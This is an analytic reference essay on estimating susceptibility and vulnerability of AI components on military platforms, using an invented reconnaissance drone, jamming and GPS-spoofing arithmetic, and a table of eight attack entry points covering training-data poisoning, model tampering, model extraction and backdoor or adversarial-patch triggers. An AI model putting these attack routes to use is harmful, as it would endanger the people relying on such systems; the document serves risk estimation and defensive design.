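# Susceptibility and vulnerability of AI components in military platforms: estimating them and setting design requirements

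## What susceptibility and vulnerability mean for an AI component

Susceptibility and vulnerability are measures from combat aircraft design. Susceptibility is the probability that an enemy weapon hits the aircraft during a mission. Vulnerability is the probability that a hit, if one occurs, destroys the aircraft or ends its mission. Designers treat them separately because different design features reduce each one. A small radar signature makes a hit less likely, and a second hydraulic line makes the aircraft more likely to survive one.

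Military aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and missiles (platforms, from here on) now carry AI components. An AI component consists of a learned model that recognises objects, navigates or steers, the processing that feeds it, and the output on which the rest of the platform acts. An enemy can defeat one without physically damaging anything. Jamming can drown the signal it depends on in noise, and spoofing can supply a false signal that the receiver accepts as true. An adversarial input, which an attacker designs to make a learned model err, can cause a wrong output while every part still works. The established measures of susceptibility and vulnerability still apply, but only after analysts decide what counts as a hit, what counts as a kill and where the component ends.

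### Aircraft combat survivability

The discipline of aircraft combat survivability studies how well an aircraft can avoid or withstand a man-made hostile environment. It grew out of heavy aircraft losses in the Vietnam War, as Bryant explains in *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability (ACCS)*, a briefing that also applies the discipline to cyber weapons. Its data also came from that war. The US Army recorded combat damage to its aircraft in Southeast Asia from 1962 to 1973, and Falcon Research and Development Company later summarised the programme and the resulting survivability improvements. The Air Force's study of its own losses, *A Comparative Analysis of USAF Fixed Wing Aircraft Losses in Southeast Asia*, has a section on whether particular modifications made aircraft less vulnerable.

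By the mid-1970s, the maker of the A-10 attack aircraft was presenting survivability as a requirement from the first drawing onwards. In *A-10 Survivability*, Arrighi counted over 100 features that reduce the aircraft's vulnerability and cited test firings against all its critical areas as verification. The manufacturer was promoting its own product, but test firings are very direct evidence. Ball's textbook, *The Fundamentals of Aircraft Combat Survivability Analysis and Design*, first appeared in 1985, with a second edition in 2003. The ideas have also spread beyond aircraft. DSIAC's *Aircraft Combat Survivability 101*, a US defence course, includes a lesson on land, sea and space systems.

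The arithmetic is short. Write P_H for susceptibility, P_K|H for vulnerability (the bar reads "given") and P_K for the probability of a kill on one mission. Then

P_K = P_H × P_K|H

and survivability, the probability of no kill, is

P_S = 1 − P_K

Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy hits the aircraft on one mission in five and that half of all hits kill. Then P_K is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and P_S is 0.9. If every mission carries the same independent risk, the chance of surviving twenty missions is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent. Halving P_H reduces P_K as much as halving P_K|H does, so the choice between them depends on what each would cost. Survivability engineers split P_H further into the steps of a kill chain, from searching for the aircraft to striking it.

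The simple product works because this scheme counts a loss as a kill only if the aircraft was hit. An aircraft that crashes because of engine wear is not counted in P_K.

The term "kill" also needs a definition. An attrition kill removes the aircraft for good (Bryant's gloss is "smoking hole"). A mission kill stops the aircraft from completing its task but leaves it able to fly again. Older documents use finer categories and don't always set the same boundaries between them. JTCG/AS's *Proposed MIL-STD-XXX Aircraft Nonnuclear Survivability/Vulnerability Terms* (1976), an unapproved draft standard from a US inter-service group, grades attrition kills by how soon the aircraft falls out of manned control: 30 seconds for a K-kill, 5 minutes for an A-kill, 30 minutes for a B-kill, and any time before the aircraft completes its mission for a C-kill. According to the draft, people commonly call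 a C-kill a "Mission Kill", although the aircraft is lost, while an aircraft that survives without completing its task has suffered a "mission abort kill". Anyone who borrows an old vulnerability figure therefore has to check which kind of kill it refers to.

### From damage to malfunction

Bryant's briefing adapts the definitions almost clause by clause to malicious code, which makes components misbehave rather than making holes in them as a shell does. *Dr. Bill (Data) Bryant, Participant*, a biographical note, lists Ball, who wrote the textbook, as co-developer of the approach. *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Weinman, 2020), also redefined the survivability terms for cyber threats and proposed a cyber kill chain.

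Bryant considers an aircraft hit by a cyber weapon once an attacker has reached and changed the aircraft's internal code and a malfunction implanted there has activated. Dormant code in an onboard computer does not yet count as a hit. Cyber vulnerability is the inability to withstand that activation. The aircraft withstands a hit if it "eventually" functions at an acceptable level while still in flight, so a system that fails but recovers in time has withstood the hit. This matters more for software than for physical structure, because a crew can reload a program in flight but cannot replace a wing.

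Bryant expects most successful cyber attacks to end in mission kills, because nearly everything aboard a combat aircraft is relevant to its mission. His scheme still gives priority to attacks that could destroy the aircraft.

In *Applying the Tenets of Aircraft Combat Survivability to Achieve Cyber Resilience*, a briefing from the US Army's aviation programme office, Barnett (2022) gives the best reason for making this translation. He objects that security practice from office computing assumes that the attacker has access and that the consequences are catastrophic. In the notation above, that comes close to setting both P_H and P_K|H to 1. Every threat then looks equally urgent, and nobody can rank a cyber threat against a missile. To make that comparison possible, Barnett wants both probabilities estimated for cyber threats. Bryant concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the effects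 of a cyber weapon are hard to predict, whereas engineers can repeat the effects of a warhead in a laboratory.

### The definitions for an AI component

Bryant's concept of a cyber hit would need to be adapted for AI components, because it requires someone to change the aircraft's code. An attacker can blind a camera or show it an adversarial input without changing any code. The software would still be identical to what the manufacturer delivered, so it would pass the integrity checks that Bryant lists among his defences.

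A search found no published version of the two measures for AI components, so this reference uses its own adaptation. The closest is *AI Under Fire* (2026), a white paper from the vendor Latent AI. It uses "AI survivability" to mean adaptability, such as whether soldiers can retune a model in the field and whether the model runs on different hardware. It does not include a probability of a hit or of a kill.

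The adaptation moves the hit to the component's output:

| Threat | What counts as a hit | What counts as withstanding it |
|---|---|---|
| Gun or missile | The warhead's blast, fragments or other damage mechanism strikes the aircraft | The aircraft eventually functions in flight at an acceptable level |
| Cyber weapon | An attacker reaches and changes the aircraft's code, and an implanted malfunction activates | The aircraft eventually functions in flight at an acceptable level |
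| Attack on an AI component | A hostile act makes the component's output wrong or missing beyond a stated tolerance | The platform avoids the kind of kill that the estimate names |

P_H is still the probability that a hit occurs on a mission, and P_K|H the probability of a kill given a hit.

Counting a hit at the model's output places the model's tendency to be fooled under susceptibility. Counting a hit as soon as hostile light or radio energy reached the sensor would be closer to the analogy with gunfire, but it would place that tendency under vulnerability. The main argument for using the output is practical. Many hostile inputs reach a model without changing anything that matters, and an engineer can identify the ones that do by looking at the output.

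The act also has to be hostile to count as a hit. A Latent AI engineer describes a test flight in which something went wrong in a control filter, and the drone reacted as though it were falling, shot up 200 feet and crashed. This was not a hit, because no enemy was involved. A former Pentagon official quoted in the white paper warns that a recognition model trained on sunlit desert performs worse in snow, which is not a hit either. But if the enemy repaints a tank to mislead the model, and the output is wrong beyond the tolerance, that is a hit. Failures without an enemy belong in a separate reliability estimate, which the platform also needs. Including them in P_H would hide how much of the risk an opponent can control.

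A learned model is always somewhat wrong, so the definition of a hit needs a stated tolerance, such as a position error of more than a set number of metres for a set number of seconds. Without one, different analysts could count a hit in every mission or in none.

### Other meanings of the same words

In cybersecurity, a vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can exploit. A survivability engineer would count the same flaw as part of susceptibility, because it makes a hit more likely. US acquisition guidance does this almost explicitly in its section *Survivability and Susceptibility*, which defines susceptibility as the degree to which a system is open to effective attack through "one or more inherent weaknesses". So a security analyst who reports "three vulnerabilities in the vision model" is describing what the engineer calls susceptibility, not the quantity the engineer means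 by "a vulnerability of 0.3".

Bryant doubts that either camp will give up its definitions. He instead offers a translation, in which reducing susceptibility corresponds roughly to what the other camp calls cybersecurity, and reducing vulnerability to what it calls cyber resiliency. Barnett is less patient and speaks of "misuse of the word Vulnerability". But specialists also mix up the terms. In a later briefing, Bryant himself uses the cybersecurity sense when he describes a risk scenario as the story of a threat "exploiting a vulnerability". The draft standard of the 1970s, written to end this sort of confusion, explains vulnerability reduction as making the aircraft less *susceptible* to damage.

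In electromagnetic compatibility, the branch of engineering that keeps electrical equipment working amid other equipment's emissions, "susceptibility" means the tendency of a device to malfunction when electromagnetic energy reaches it. Engineers typically report it as the field strength or current at which the malfunction starts, so it is not a probability and does not measure how likely an enemy is to use a transmitter. The acquisition guidance defines susceptibility in the combat sense, then in the next sentence refers the reader to MIL-STD-461 and MIL-STD-464, the US military standards on electromagnetic effects, which use the electromagnetic sense. The two senses are related for an AI component, because a strong radio field that scrambles the camera's electronics also makes the component's output wrong. A poor result in a compatibility test is therefore one reason to expect a higher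 P_H.

The safest habit is to write "weakness" for a flaw, to keep "vulnerability" for P_K|H, and to say "electromagnetic susceptibility" in full.

### The parts of an AI component

An AI component has four parts that work in sequence. A sensor turns something in the world into data. Preprocessing puts the data into the form the model needs, for instance by cropping and rescaling an image or removing noise. The model computes a result from the data. The output stage passes the result to the rest of the platform as a position, a label or a steering command, often with a confidence score.

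Green describes a fielded system with this structure, a mobile ground-based surveillance post called G-BOSS. Optical and infrared sensors supply video, learned models detect people and vehicles in the video, and the software tracks each detected object from frame to frame and groups objects into clusters.

Unlike the other three parts, the model follows rules that nobody wrote down. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), from Sandia National Laboratories, calls such a component an "unknown complex phenomenon", learned from collected data without explicit programming. An engineer can read the preprocessing code to work out how it will handle an odd input, but mostly has to run the model to find out what it will do.

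### An example drone

An invented reconnaissance drone can serve as an example; all its numbers are illustrative. The drone looks for enemy vehicles along a stretch of road and reports what it finds. Normally, a radio link connects it to its operator and satellite navigation gives its position. When both fail, as expected near an enemy with jammers, the drone falls back on a camera and a neural network. The network works out where the drone is by matching the camera's images of the ground with stored images, and it also recognises vehicles in the camera's images.

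The platform starts using the AI component when the enemy jams the radio link or the satellite signal, so the jamming itself does not count as a hit on the component. A hit occurs if the enemy then causes the network's position or its vehicle reports to be wrong or missing beyond the tolerance.

The kill in this example is a mission kill, meaning that the drone fails to deliver a usable report. A crash on the way counts because the report is lost. It is also a mission kill if the drone lands undamaged but delivers a confident report of an empty road when a column of vehicles was standing on it, and this error may well go unnoticed. Gunfire that brings the drone down is a separate threat with its own P_H and P_K|H, and the estimate for the AI component excludes it.

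### Where the component ends

The drone could also check the network's position against a rough estimate from inertial sensors, which track motion without any outside signal. If the network's position strays too far from the inertial one, the drone discards it and uses the inertial position for a while. Does this check make the AI component harder to hit, or the drone better at surviving a hit?

The meaning of susceptibility and vulnerability depends on where the engineer draws the line around the component. Let *e* be the probability that a hostile act makes the network's position estimate wrong on a mission, *c* the probability that the cross-check then catches the error and supplies a usable position instead, and *k* the probability that an error makes the mission fail if the check misses it. For simplicity, errors that the check catches have no effect on the mission.

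- With the check inside the boundary, a caught error never reaches the output. So P_H = *e*(1 − *c*) and P_K|H = *k*.
- With the check outside, every error is a hit, and the check helps the drone survive it. So P_H = *e* and P_K|H = (1 − *c*)*k*.

Both products equal *e*(1 − *c*)*k*, so the choice of boundary does not change the drone's P_K. For example, with *e* = 0.4, *c* = 0.75 and *k* = 0.5 (illustrative values, not estimates for the drone), the first boundary gives 0.10 × 0.5 and the second gives 0.4 × 0.125, both of which equal 0.05.

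The combined risk estimate can be wrong when two organisations draw the line between susceptibility and vulnerability differently. Suppose the supplier of the vision system tests it with the check included and reports a P_H of 0.10, while the drone's manufacturer treats the check as its own safeguard and reports a P_K|H of 0.125. Each figure is correct, but their product is 0.0125, a quarter of the true risk, because the check is counted twice. If both organisations leave the check out, the product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, four times the true risk. A reader could not detect either error from the reported figures alone, so the boundary has to be set before anyone makes an estimate.

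A check that can only reject an answer, without supplying a replacement, turns a wrong output into a missing one. If the gap outlasts the tolerance, it still counts as a hit, so such a check inside the boundary may leave P_H unchanged. It can change P_K|H, however, because a drone alerted that it has no valid position may have better options than one navigating by a wrong position.

For the example drone, the boundary encloses the camera, the preprocessing, the network and its two outputs (position and vehicle reports). The inertial sensors, the cross-check and the flight controller lie outside it, as does any fallback mode, a simpler way of operating that the drone switches to when the network appears unreliable. P_K|H accounts for anything these outside parts do to save the mission. With this boundary, the supplier can test everything inside it on a bench, without the airframe.

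## Finding where the platform can be detected, jammed or spoofed

Once engineers have drawn the boundary around the AI component, they can list every route by which an enemy could reach across it and make the output wrong or missing. To build this exposure list, they trace each input back from the model, through the preprocessing and the sensor, to something the platform's owner does not control, such as a hillside, a radio band or a supplier's server. For each route, they record who could alter the input, from where, and with what knowledge.

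The trace has to cover inputs supplied before the flight as well as live ones. A camera frame reaches the model within milliseconds, but the training images shaped the model months earlier, and someone loaded the stored maps the evening before the flight. The trace should also cover data that the model never receives directly. For example, navigation software may use a rough position to choose a stored map and a clock to align readings from different sensors. An error in the position or the clock can make the model's output wrong even when the camera works correctly.

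The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, uses "attack surface" for the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or extract data. The chapter adds that an adversary can also alter the environment so that the component misclassifies an object, without going through the traditional attack surface. A list of attack routes that starts from the computer network would miss this one, which is a good reason to start from the platform's surroundings.

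The knowledge column helps to separate easy attacks from hard ones. A jamming crew needs to know which frequencies to cover but nothing about the model. An attacker who wants the model to mistake a tank for a truck does better with a copy of it, which they may be able to recover from a crashed drone. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that adversaries can replicate a drone's hardware within weeks, and that Ukrainian developers encrypt the onboard software to slow them down. These developers often save money by building on open-source vision models, which the enemy can also download.

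Another column can record whether an attack damages integrity, availability or confidentiality, the three kinds of harm that *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) uses to sort attacks. Loss of integrity or availability can be a hit, because the AI component then gives a wrong output or none at all. Loss of confidentiality is not itself a hit, but an enemy who has stolen the model has a better chance of causing one later.

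### The eight entry points in the SABER briefing

A ready-made checklist helps catch routes that the trace missed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called SABER to build a red team for battlefield AI. Bastian's (2025) briefing for prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, shows the whole path from sensors through training to the deployed model and marks eight points where an attacker could enter. The left-hand column below follows his list, and the other columns apply it to the example drone.

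| Entry point | What it would be for the drone | Who, and from where | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulate the environment to poison training data | Ground and vehicles that the developers photograph | Anyone who can reach the scene first | Where the developers collect images |
| 2. Manipulate sensors directly | The camera | Someone within the camera's view, or near the parked drone | The type of camera |
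| 3. Corrupt the feed from sensor to data store | Flight recordings on their way to the developers | An intruder or insider at the base | How the recordings travel |
| 4. Enter the database to poison data | The archive of training images | An intruder or insider at the developer's | The archive's layout |
| 5. Manipulate the model directly | The model file before loading | An intruder, insider or supplier | The model's format, at least |
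| 6. Degrade the inference feed | Frames on their way from camera to network | Someone who has planted code on board, or who has a strong transmitter nearby | The onboard software or electronics |
| 7. Probe to extract information about the model or its training data | A captured drone or a stolen copy | Whoever holds it, at leisure | How to get past the encryption |
| 8. Add a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch | The road and the vehicles on it | Enemy troops on the spot | A planted trigger, or some knowledge of the model |

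Four of the eight (1, 3, 4 and 5) corrupt the training data or the model before the drone takes off, so an exposure list that covered only the flight would leave them out.

The checklist does not replace the trace, because it doesn't list every input separately. Suppose the drone's software uses the last satellite position from before the jamming to choose which stored images to compare with the camera's view. The position and the stored images are both inputs, but neither has its own line in the briefing. If the position is false, the network compares a good picture with images of the wrong piece of ground. The briefing also has no line for detection, because an enemy who only observes the platform alters nothing.

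Sources disagree on which routes deserve the most attention. The National Academies chapter argues that the most likely attacks will come through cyber access to the data, the model or the software, and that conventional threats of this kind often outweigh new ones specific to AI. That seems right for a networked aircraft with a long supply chain. A small drone over a front line is also exposed to anyone nearby with a transmitter, who needs no access to its computers. Bastian wrote in March 2025 that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on the model itself in an operational setting. Such attacks belong on the list, but there is much less field evidence for them than for jamming.

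### What reveals a platform

An enemy who wants to attack a particular platform usually has to find it first. A radio link makes this easier, because the transmitter lies where bearings from two receivers cross. The operator's station also transmits, so it can be located the same way.

An enemy can often detect a radar from well beyond the range at which the radar detects anything. The strength of a radar pulse falls with the square of the distance it travels to the enemy's receiver. An echo is weaker because the pulse spreads out on its way to an object and the echo spreads again on its way back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of the distance to the object. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is harder to detect from the side because it keeps most of its energy in a narrow beam, although a detector in the beam's path will register it. Engines, motors and electronics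 give off heat, which an infrared camera can detect without emitting anything that would warn the platform.

The war in Ukraine shows that emissions can expose equipment and its operators to attack. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes how Ukraine focused its fire on the Russian radars that locate artillery, and how Russian forces later moved from large radars to much smaller ones. Russian drones also spot guns by their muzzle flashes. Specialised Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian drone operators and electronic warfare equipment, so jamming crews are now targets too.

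A platform can also be predictable without emitting anything. Bastian compares a self-driving ground vehicle with a drone, listing "predictable paths" for the vehicle and an approach from any direction for the drone. An enemy who knows which road a vehicle will take can prepare the scene in advance. The example drone can move more freely, but it has to observe one particular stretch of road, so the end of its route is easy to guess.

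Onboard AI can reduce a platform's radio emissions. A drone that navigates and recognises vehicles by itself needs no continuous control link and no video stream to an operator. The example drone still has to deliver its report, but it can do so in one short transmission, which gives a direction finder far less signal to locate it by than an hour of video would, or it can bring the report home and transmit nothing. Steering a drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable also leaves no radio signal to detect or jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that such drones now make up 70 per cent of those the Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

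AI can also add emissions if it depends on active sensors. The ground vehicle in Bastian's comparison carries lidar and radar and provides some of its own illumination, while the drone relies on ambient light, an optical camera and an optional thermal camera. This makes the drone harder to detect but gives it fewer ways to check its camera data.

Some attacks work without the enemy detecting the platform. Some jammers run continuously around whatever they protect and affect any receiver that comes close, even if no one has noticed it. The exposure list should show, for each route, whether the enemy has to find the platform first, because multiplying by a probability of detection when detection is not needed makes the estimate too low.

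### The jamming ratio

Jamming works when the unwanted power at the receiver is large enough compared with the wanted power. Engineers express this as the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S. In open space both powers fall with the square of the distance, so

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

Here P_J and P_S are the powers that the jammer and the wanted transmitter radiate towards the receiver, and d_J and d_S are their distances from it. The formula assumes a clear line of sight, signals in the same band, and a receiving antenna that picks up both equally well.

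In a generic example, an operator transmits at 1 watt and a 10-watt jammer is 15 kilometres away. A drone flies in a straight line from the operator towards the jammer.

| Distance from operator | Distance from jammer | J/S |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 10 km | 10 × (5/10)² = 2.5 |
| 7.5 km | 7.5 km | 10 × 1² = 10 |
| 12 km | 3 km | 10 × (12/3)² = 160 |

If this link fails at a ratio of 10, the operator loses the drone halfway. Quadrupling the operator's power would move that point out to 10 kilometres, but it would also double the distance at which an enemy receiver could detect the operator.

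Satellite navigation is an extreme case of the same formula. The signals are about as strong as a couple of light bulbs and travel over 20,000 kilometres to reach Earth (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). A jammer 20 kilometres away is a thousand times closer, so if it radiated the same power towards the receiver as the satellite does, its signal would arrive a million times stronger.

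The ratio at which a link fails depends on the receiver and on how the signal uses its band. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its older X2 drone used fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming from 2022 onwards. Near Pokrovsk, according to a Ukrainian soldier cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, Russian drones arrived on a new frequency that Ukrainian countermeasures were not ready for. Several villages fell before the defenders adapted. An estimate of jamming therefore becomes outdated when either side changes its radios.

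Terrain and the curve of the Earth also limit a transmitter's reach. By the usual rule of thumb, a transmitter at sea level has a line of sight of about 225 kilometres to an aircraft at 3,000 metres, but only about 40 kilometres to a drone at 100 metres. Flying low therefore shields a drone from distant jammers, but also from its own operator's signals. CSIS describes two Russian approaches to jamming drones: powerful installations that cover large areas, and portable sets that protect valuable equipment within roughly 200 to 300 metres, where an attacking drone makes its final approach. Colonel Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, says that jamming by a drone's own side also interferes with it. Friendly jamming therefore belongs on the exposure list as a source of missing signals, though not as a hostile act.

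### From a jammed signal to a wrong output

To decide whether a jammed signal counts as a hit, the engineer has to trace its effect from the receiver to the component's output. The path depends on what the signal carried.

If the model runs on a computer at the ground station, the camera's images cross the radio link, and jamming causes missing or damaged frames. When a frame is lost, the software may pass nothing to the model, which leaves a gap in the output. It may instead repeat the last good frame until the next one arrives, in which case the model can keep reporting an empty road, with its usual confidence, after vehicles have driven onto it. Repeating the frame is worse, and the fault is easy to overlook on a test bench with a good connection. The example drone avoids this problem because a wire connects its camera to the computer running the model, although a strong enough radio field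 could still disturb the electronics.

When a model takes its data from a receiver, such as a radar's, jamming adds noise that the training data may not have contained, and learned models handle such data badly. The National Academies chapter warns that even a little extra noise, perhaps invisible to the human eye, can cause a model to make errors, and that models cannot reliably detect when their input differs from their training data. A high confidence score is therefore weak evidence that the input was sound.

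A platform that loses its satellite signal can lose its position and often precise time. Without a position, the software may open the wrong map or search too large an area to finish in time. Without a shared clock, it may pair a camera image with an inertial reading from a different moment. Later stages can therefore perform worse even when the model's labels are correct. In the planned exercise with a ground vehicle, Bastian expects disturbed sensor data to directly affect the vehicle's position, its object labels and its map of the surroundings, which in turn affect its route planning and speed.

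Fog, heavy rain and a dirty lens can produce symptoms similar to those of an attack. The National Academies chapter calls all of this "AI corruption", whether the cause is deliberate or not, so an analyst has to remove the unintentional cases from any figures collected under that term before using them for P_H.

### How a false signal enters the estimate

Platforms commonly combine their sensors into a running estimate of position, speed and heading, called the state estimate. A standard method, the Kalman filter, predicts the next position from the previous one and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

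new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_m²)

The weight K depends on the error the designers expect in the prediction (σ_p) and the measurement (σ_m). The more accurate a sensor normally is, the further one of its measurements can move the estimate.

Suppose the prediction is exactly right, but the filter assigns it an uncertainty of 20 metres and assigns satellite positions an uncertainty of only 5 metres. K is then 400/425, or 0.94. A false satellite position 50 metres to the east moves the estimate 47 metres east. The filter's stated uncertainty also shrinks from 20 metres to about 5, because the filter has received a measurement from a normally accurate sensor. Every downstream check that relies on the stated uncertainty will therefore treat the estimate as more accurate, although its error has grown from zero to 47 metres.

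Designers usually add a gate, which rejects measurements too far from the prediction. In this example, a gate set at three standard deviations would reject anything more than about 62 metres away. It would discard a false position a kilometre off, leaving the filter with a missing value, but it would accept the one 50 metres off. Since each prediction starts from the previous estimate, a run of small accepted errors can add up to a large one.

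A platform can respond more easily to a missing measurement than to a plausible false one. When a measurement is missing, the filter continues from its prediction and its stated uncertainty grows every second, so the platform can switch to a fallback mode once the uncertainty passes a limit. A plausible false value does not trigger that switch. Jamming can still sometimes do more harm than spoofing. An error of 47 metres may not matter to a drone looking for a road, but ten minutes without any position could end its mission.

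False positions are well known to spread between systems in airliners. Hunt reports that false satellite signals shift the aircraft's position on the cockpit map by miles, set off "pull up" warnings at safe altitudes, and cause errors in clocks and weather radar. Pilots respond by switching off the terrain alarm. Ron Hay, who heads an international pilots' federation, fears that crews will stop trusting the warnings altogether, in which case spoofing would have weakened the alarm without attacking it directly. The errors can also outlast the false signal. Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026) reports that experts advise resetting all systems after every affected flight to clear corrupted data from the aircraft's memory. The example drone has the same problem if it stores a false satellite position just before jamming blocks the signal.

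Radar and lidar can be deceived in a similar way. Both calculate distance from the time an echo takes to return, and a delay of one microsecond corresponds to 150 metres. A false echo with a different delay can add a nonexistent object or make a real one appear at the wrong distance. A model that recognises obstacles from these readings then receives well-formed data about a false scene. The nearest equivalent for a camera is to change the scene itself with decoys or specially designed patterns.

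### What the interference counts measure

Satellite-navigation interference is the best-documented of these exposures, because civil aircraft record it every day. The Latvian air navigation service counted 26 cases in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). From January to October 2026 it counted 848 cases, 27.7 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. In Finland, interference appears to have increased. Mondo gives 1,704 cases there in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, a monthly rate almost 50 per cent higher. Worldwide, interference affects around 900 flights a day, according to an estimate cited by Hunt from Benoit Figuet, a Zurich researcher whose company tracks it.

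Counts of aircraft affected by a navigation disruption can vary widely between sources. On the evening of 9 November 2026, something disrupted satellite navigation over the Netherlands and neighbouring countries for about 20 minutes. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) takes its figure from an analyst's reconstruction of tracking data. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) cites another tracking service, which found around fifty. Seven crews bound for Schiphol Airport reported a problem. The Belgian air navigation service received no reports, although the disturbance also appeared over Belgium. Dutch air traffic control thinks jamming is likely, but investigators have not established the cause.

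The number of "hits" that evening was therefore 80, 50 or 7, depending on the tolerance and on who was counting. It could even be one under the rule used in *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity*, by Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues. To avoid counting duplicate reports, the paper treats a wave of spoofing that affects many flights over one region as a single incident. It compiles more than 200 publicly reported satellite incidents from 1962 to 2026 and finds that interference with satellite navigation has become more common.

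These figures are good evidence that interference is common and that its rate can change severalfold within a few years, but none of them is a susceptibility. The Latvian count, for instance, gives no rate per flight, because it leaves out flights that had no trouble. Receiver height also matters. The Dutch reconstruction put the possible source at sea level, 148 to 204 kilometres north of Texel, well below the horizon of a drone flying at 100 metres near that coast. And airliners are mostly not the intended targets, whereas an enemy will try to jam a military drone. To get a number for a particular mission, an analyst still has to find out which jammers are near the route and how high the platform will fly.

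### Drones that fly on without a link

On the battlefield, jamming has pushed both sides towards drones that can finish a task after losing contact. They usually do this with target lock, in which an operator picks a target on the video and the onboard software follows it in the camera's images and steers towards it. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, calls target lock quite useful because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. He adds that some drones already navigate as the example drone does. Drones can also lose contact without enemy action. For example, one strike drone communicates by satellite, and sharp manoeuvres or steep dives can turn its antenna away.

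CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, many of whom have an interest in the result. Frontline operators told CSIS that small, cheap drones usually succeed in 10 to 15 per cent of missions, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Compared with a skilled pilot, the improvement would be 1.4 to 2.7 times, rather than the "three to four times" given in the study's summary. The figure also does not isolate the effect of resisting jamming, because the same software compensates for clumsy steering and video delays.

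Claims for individual products need the same caution. According to CSIS's profile of the Ukrainian company ZIR System, the company's module can lock on to targets from 1 kilometre away and operate autonomously up to 3 kilometres away, even under heavy jamming. Skydio says it raised the maximum altitude of its camera-based navigation from 30 metres to 300. These figures are useful for deciding what to test, but they are of little use for estimating P_H because none of them measures the rate of wrong outputs under attack.

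Early independent assessments were more skeptical. Breaking Defense reported in early 2024 that AI-equipped drones on either side had made no measurable difference after more than four months at the front, and quoted a Center for a New American Security report that called the autonomy claims for Russia's Lancet drone "unverified". That finding predates the large-scale use of AI targeting, which the newsletter Trench Art dates to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for medium-range ones. Russia has followed. The Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, quoted in The Strategist, describes new Russian strike drones with onboard recognition and says that Russia already uses them extensively.

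Wider use of AI has not brought full autonomy. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles's summary of *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, most AI at the front performs narrow tasks such as tracking a target or correcting a route, especially where jamming disrupts communications. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites a Kyiv Independent investigation that attributes the lack of full autonomy to the limited computing power a small drone can carry. The National Guard's turn to cables also suggests that onboard recognition has not fully solved the jamming problem. If it had, a force under constant jamming would have less reason to fly most of its drones on a cable.

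The evidence indicates that onboard recognition often lets a drone continue where it would previously have failed. It is much less clear how often the drone then does the right thing. If the enemy cuts the link with probability *q*, and a drone without autonomy always fails when it loses its link, its mission fails from this cause with probability *q*. If onboard perception fails with probability *r* once the link is gone, autonomy reduces that probability to *q* × *r*. The improvement is large when *r* is small, but the enemy can also try to increase *r*.

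In the planned drone exercise that Bastian describes, electronic warfare first removes human control, and the red team then manipulates the sensor input to redirect the drone. The war in Ukraine shows signs of the same shift. CSIS reports that recognition software sees through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but that engineers have to keep retraining it on new battlefield data because the enemy's methods of concealment change. An operator watching the video might catch some of the resulting errors, but jamming cuts the operator off from the drone. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could endanger friendly forces or civilians after a system error.

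The example drone's exposure list changes when it loses the link and the satellite signal. While it has both, the main threat is a transmitter within line of sight, and the drone's operator may notice the interference. CSIS describes a Ukrainian targeting system, VGI-9, that displays the link's signal-to-noise ratio on the pilot's screen, where a value near zero indicates heavy jamming. Once both signals are lost, an enemy can affect the drone in flight mainly through the camera's view of the road, the stored images and the last satellite position. Enemy troops on that road can change what the camera records without transmitting anything, for example by repainting a vehicle, and a signal-to-noise display would not show this.

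## How crafted inputs and corrupted training data mislead a model

Whether repainting a vehicle or putting a printed pattern on its roof misleads a model depends on how the model computes its answer from the pixels. Some changes reverse the answer even though a person would barely notice them, while many conspicuous changes have no effect.

### Why a small change can reverse the answer

A learned model computes its answer by combining the values in an image with a large set of internal numbers, called weights. During training, software gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on example images. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to increase the error. Both methods choose their adjustments using the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each adjustable number would change the error.

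Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, a review of attacks on airborne recognition, give the usual definition. An altered image x_adv is an adversarial example if

f(x_adv) ≠ y, while ‖x − x_adv‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x the original image, y its correct label, ‖x − x_adv‖ the distance between the two images, and ε the largest change allowed.

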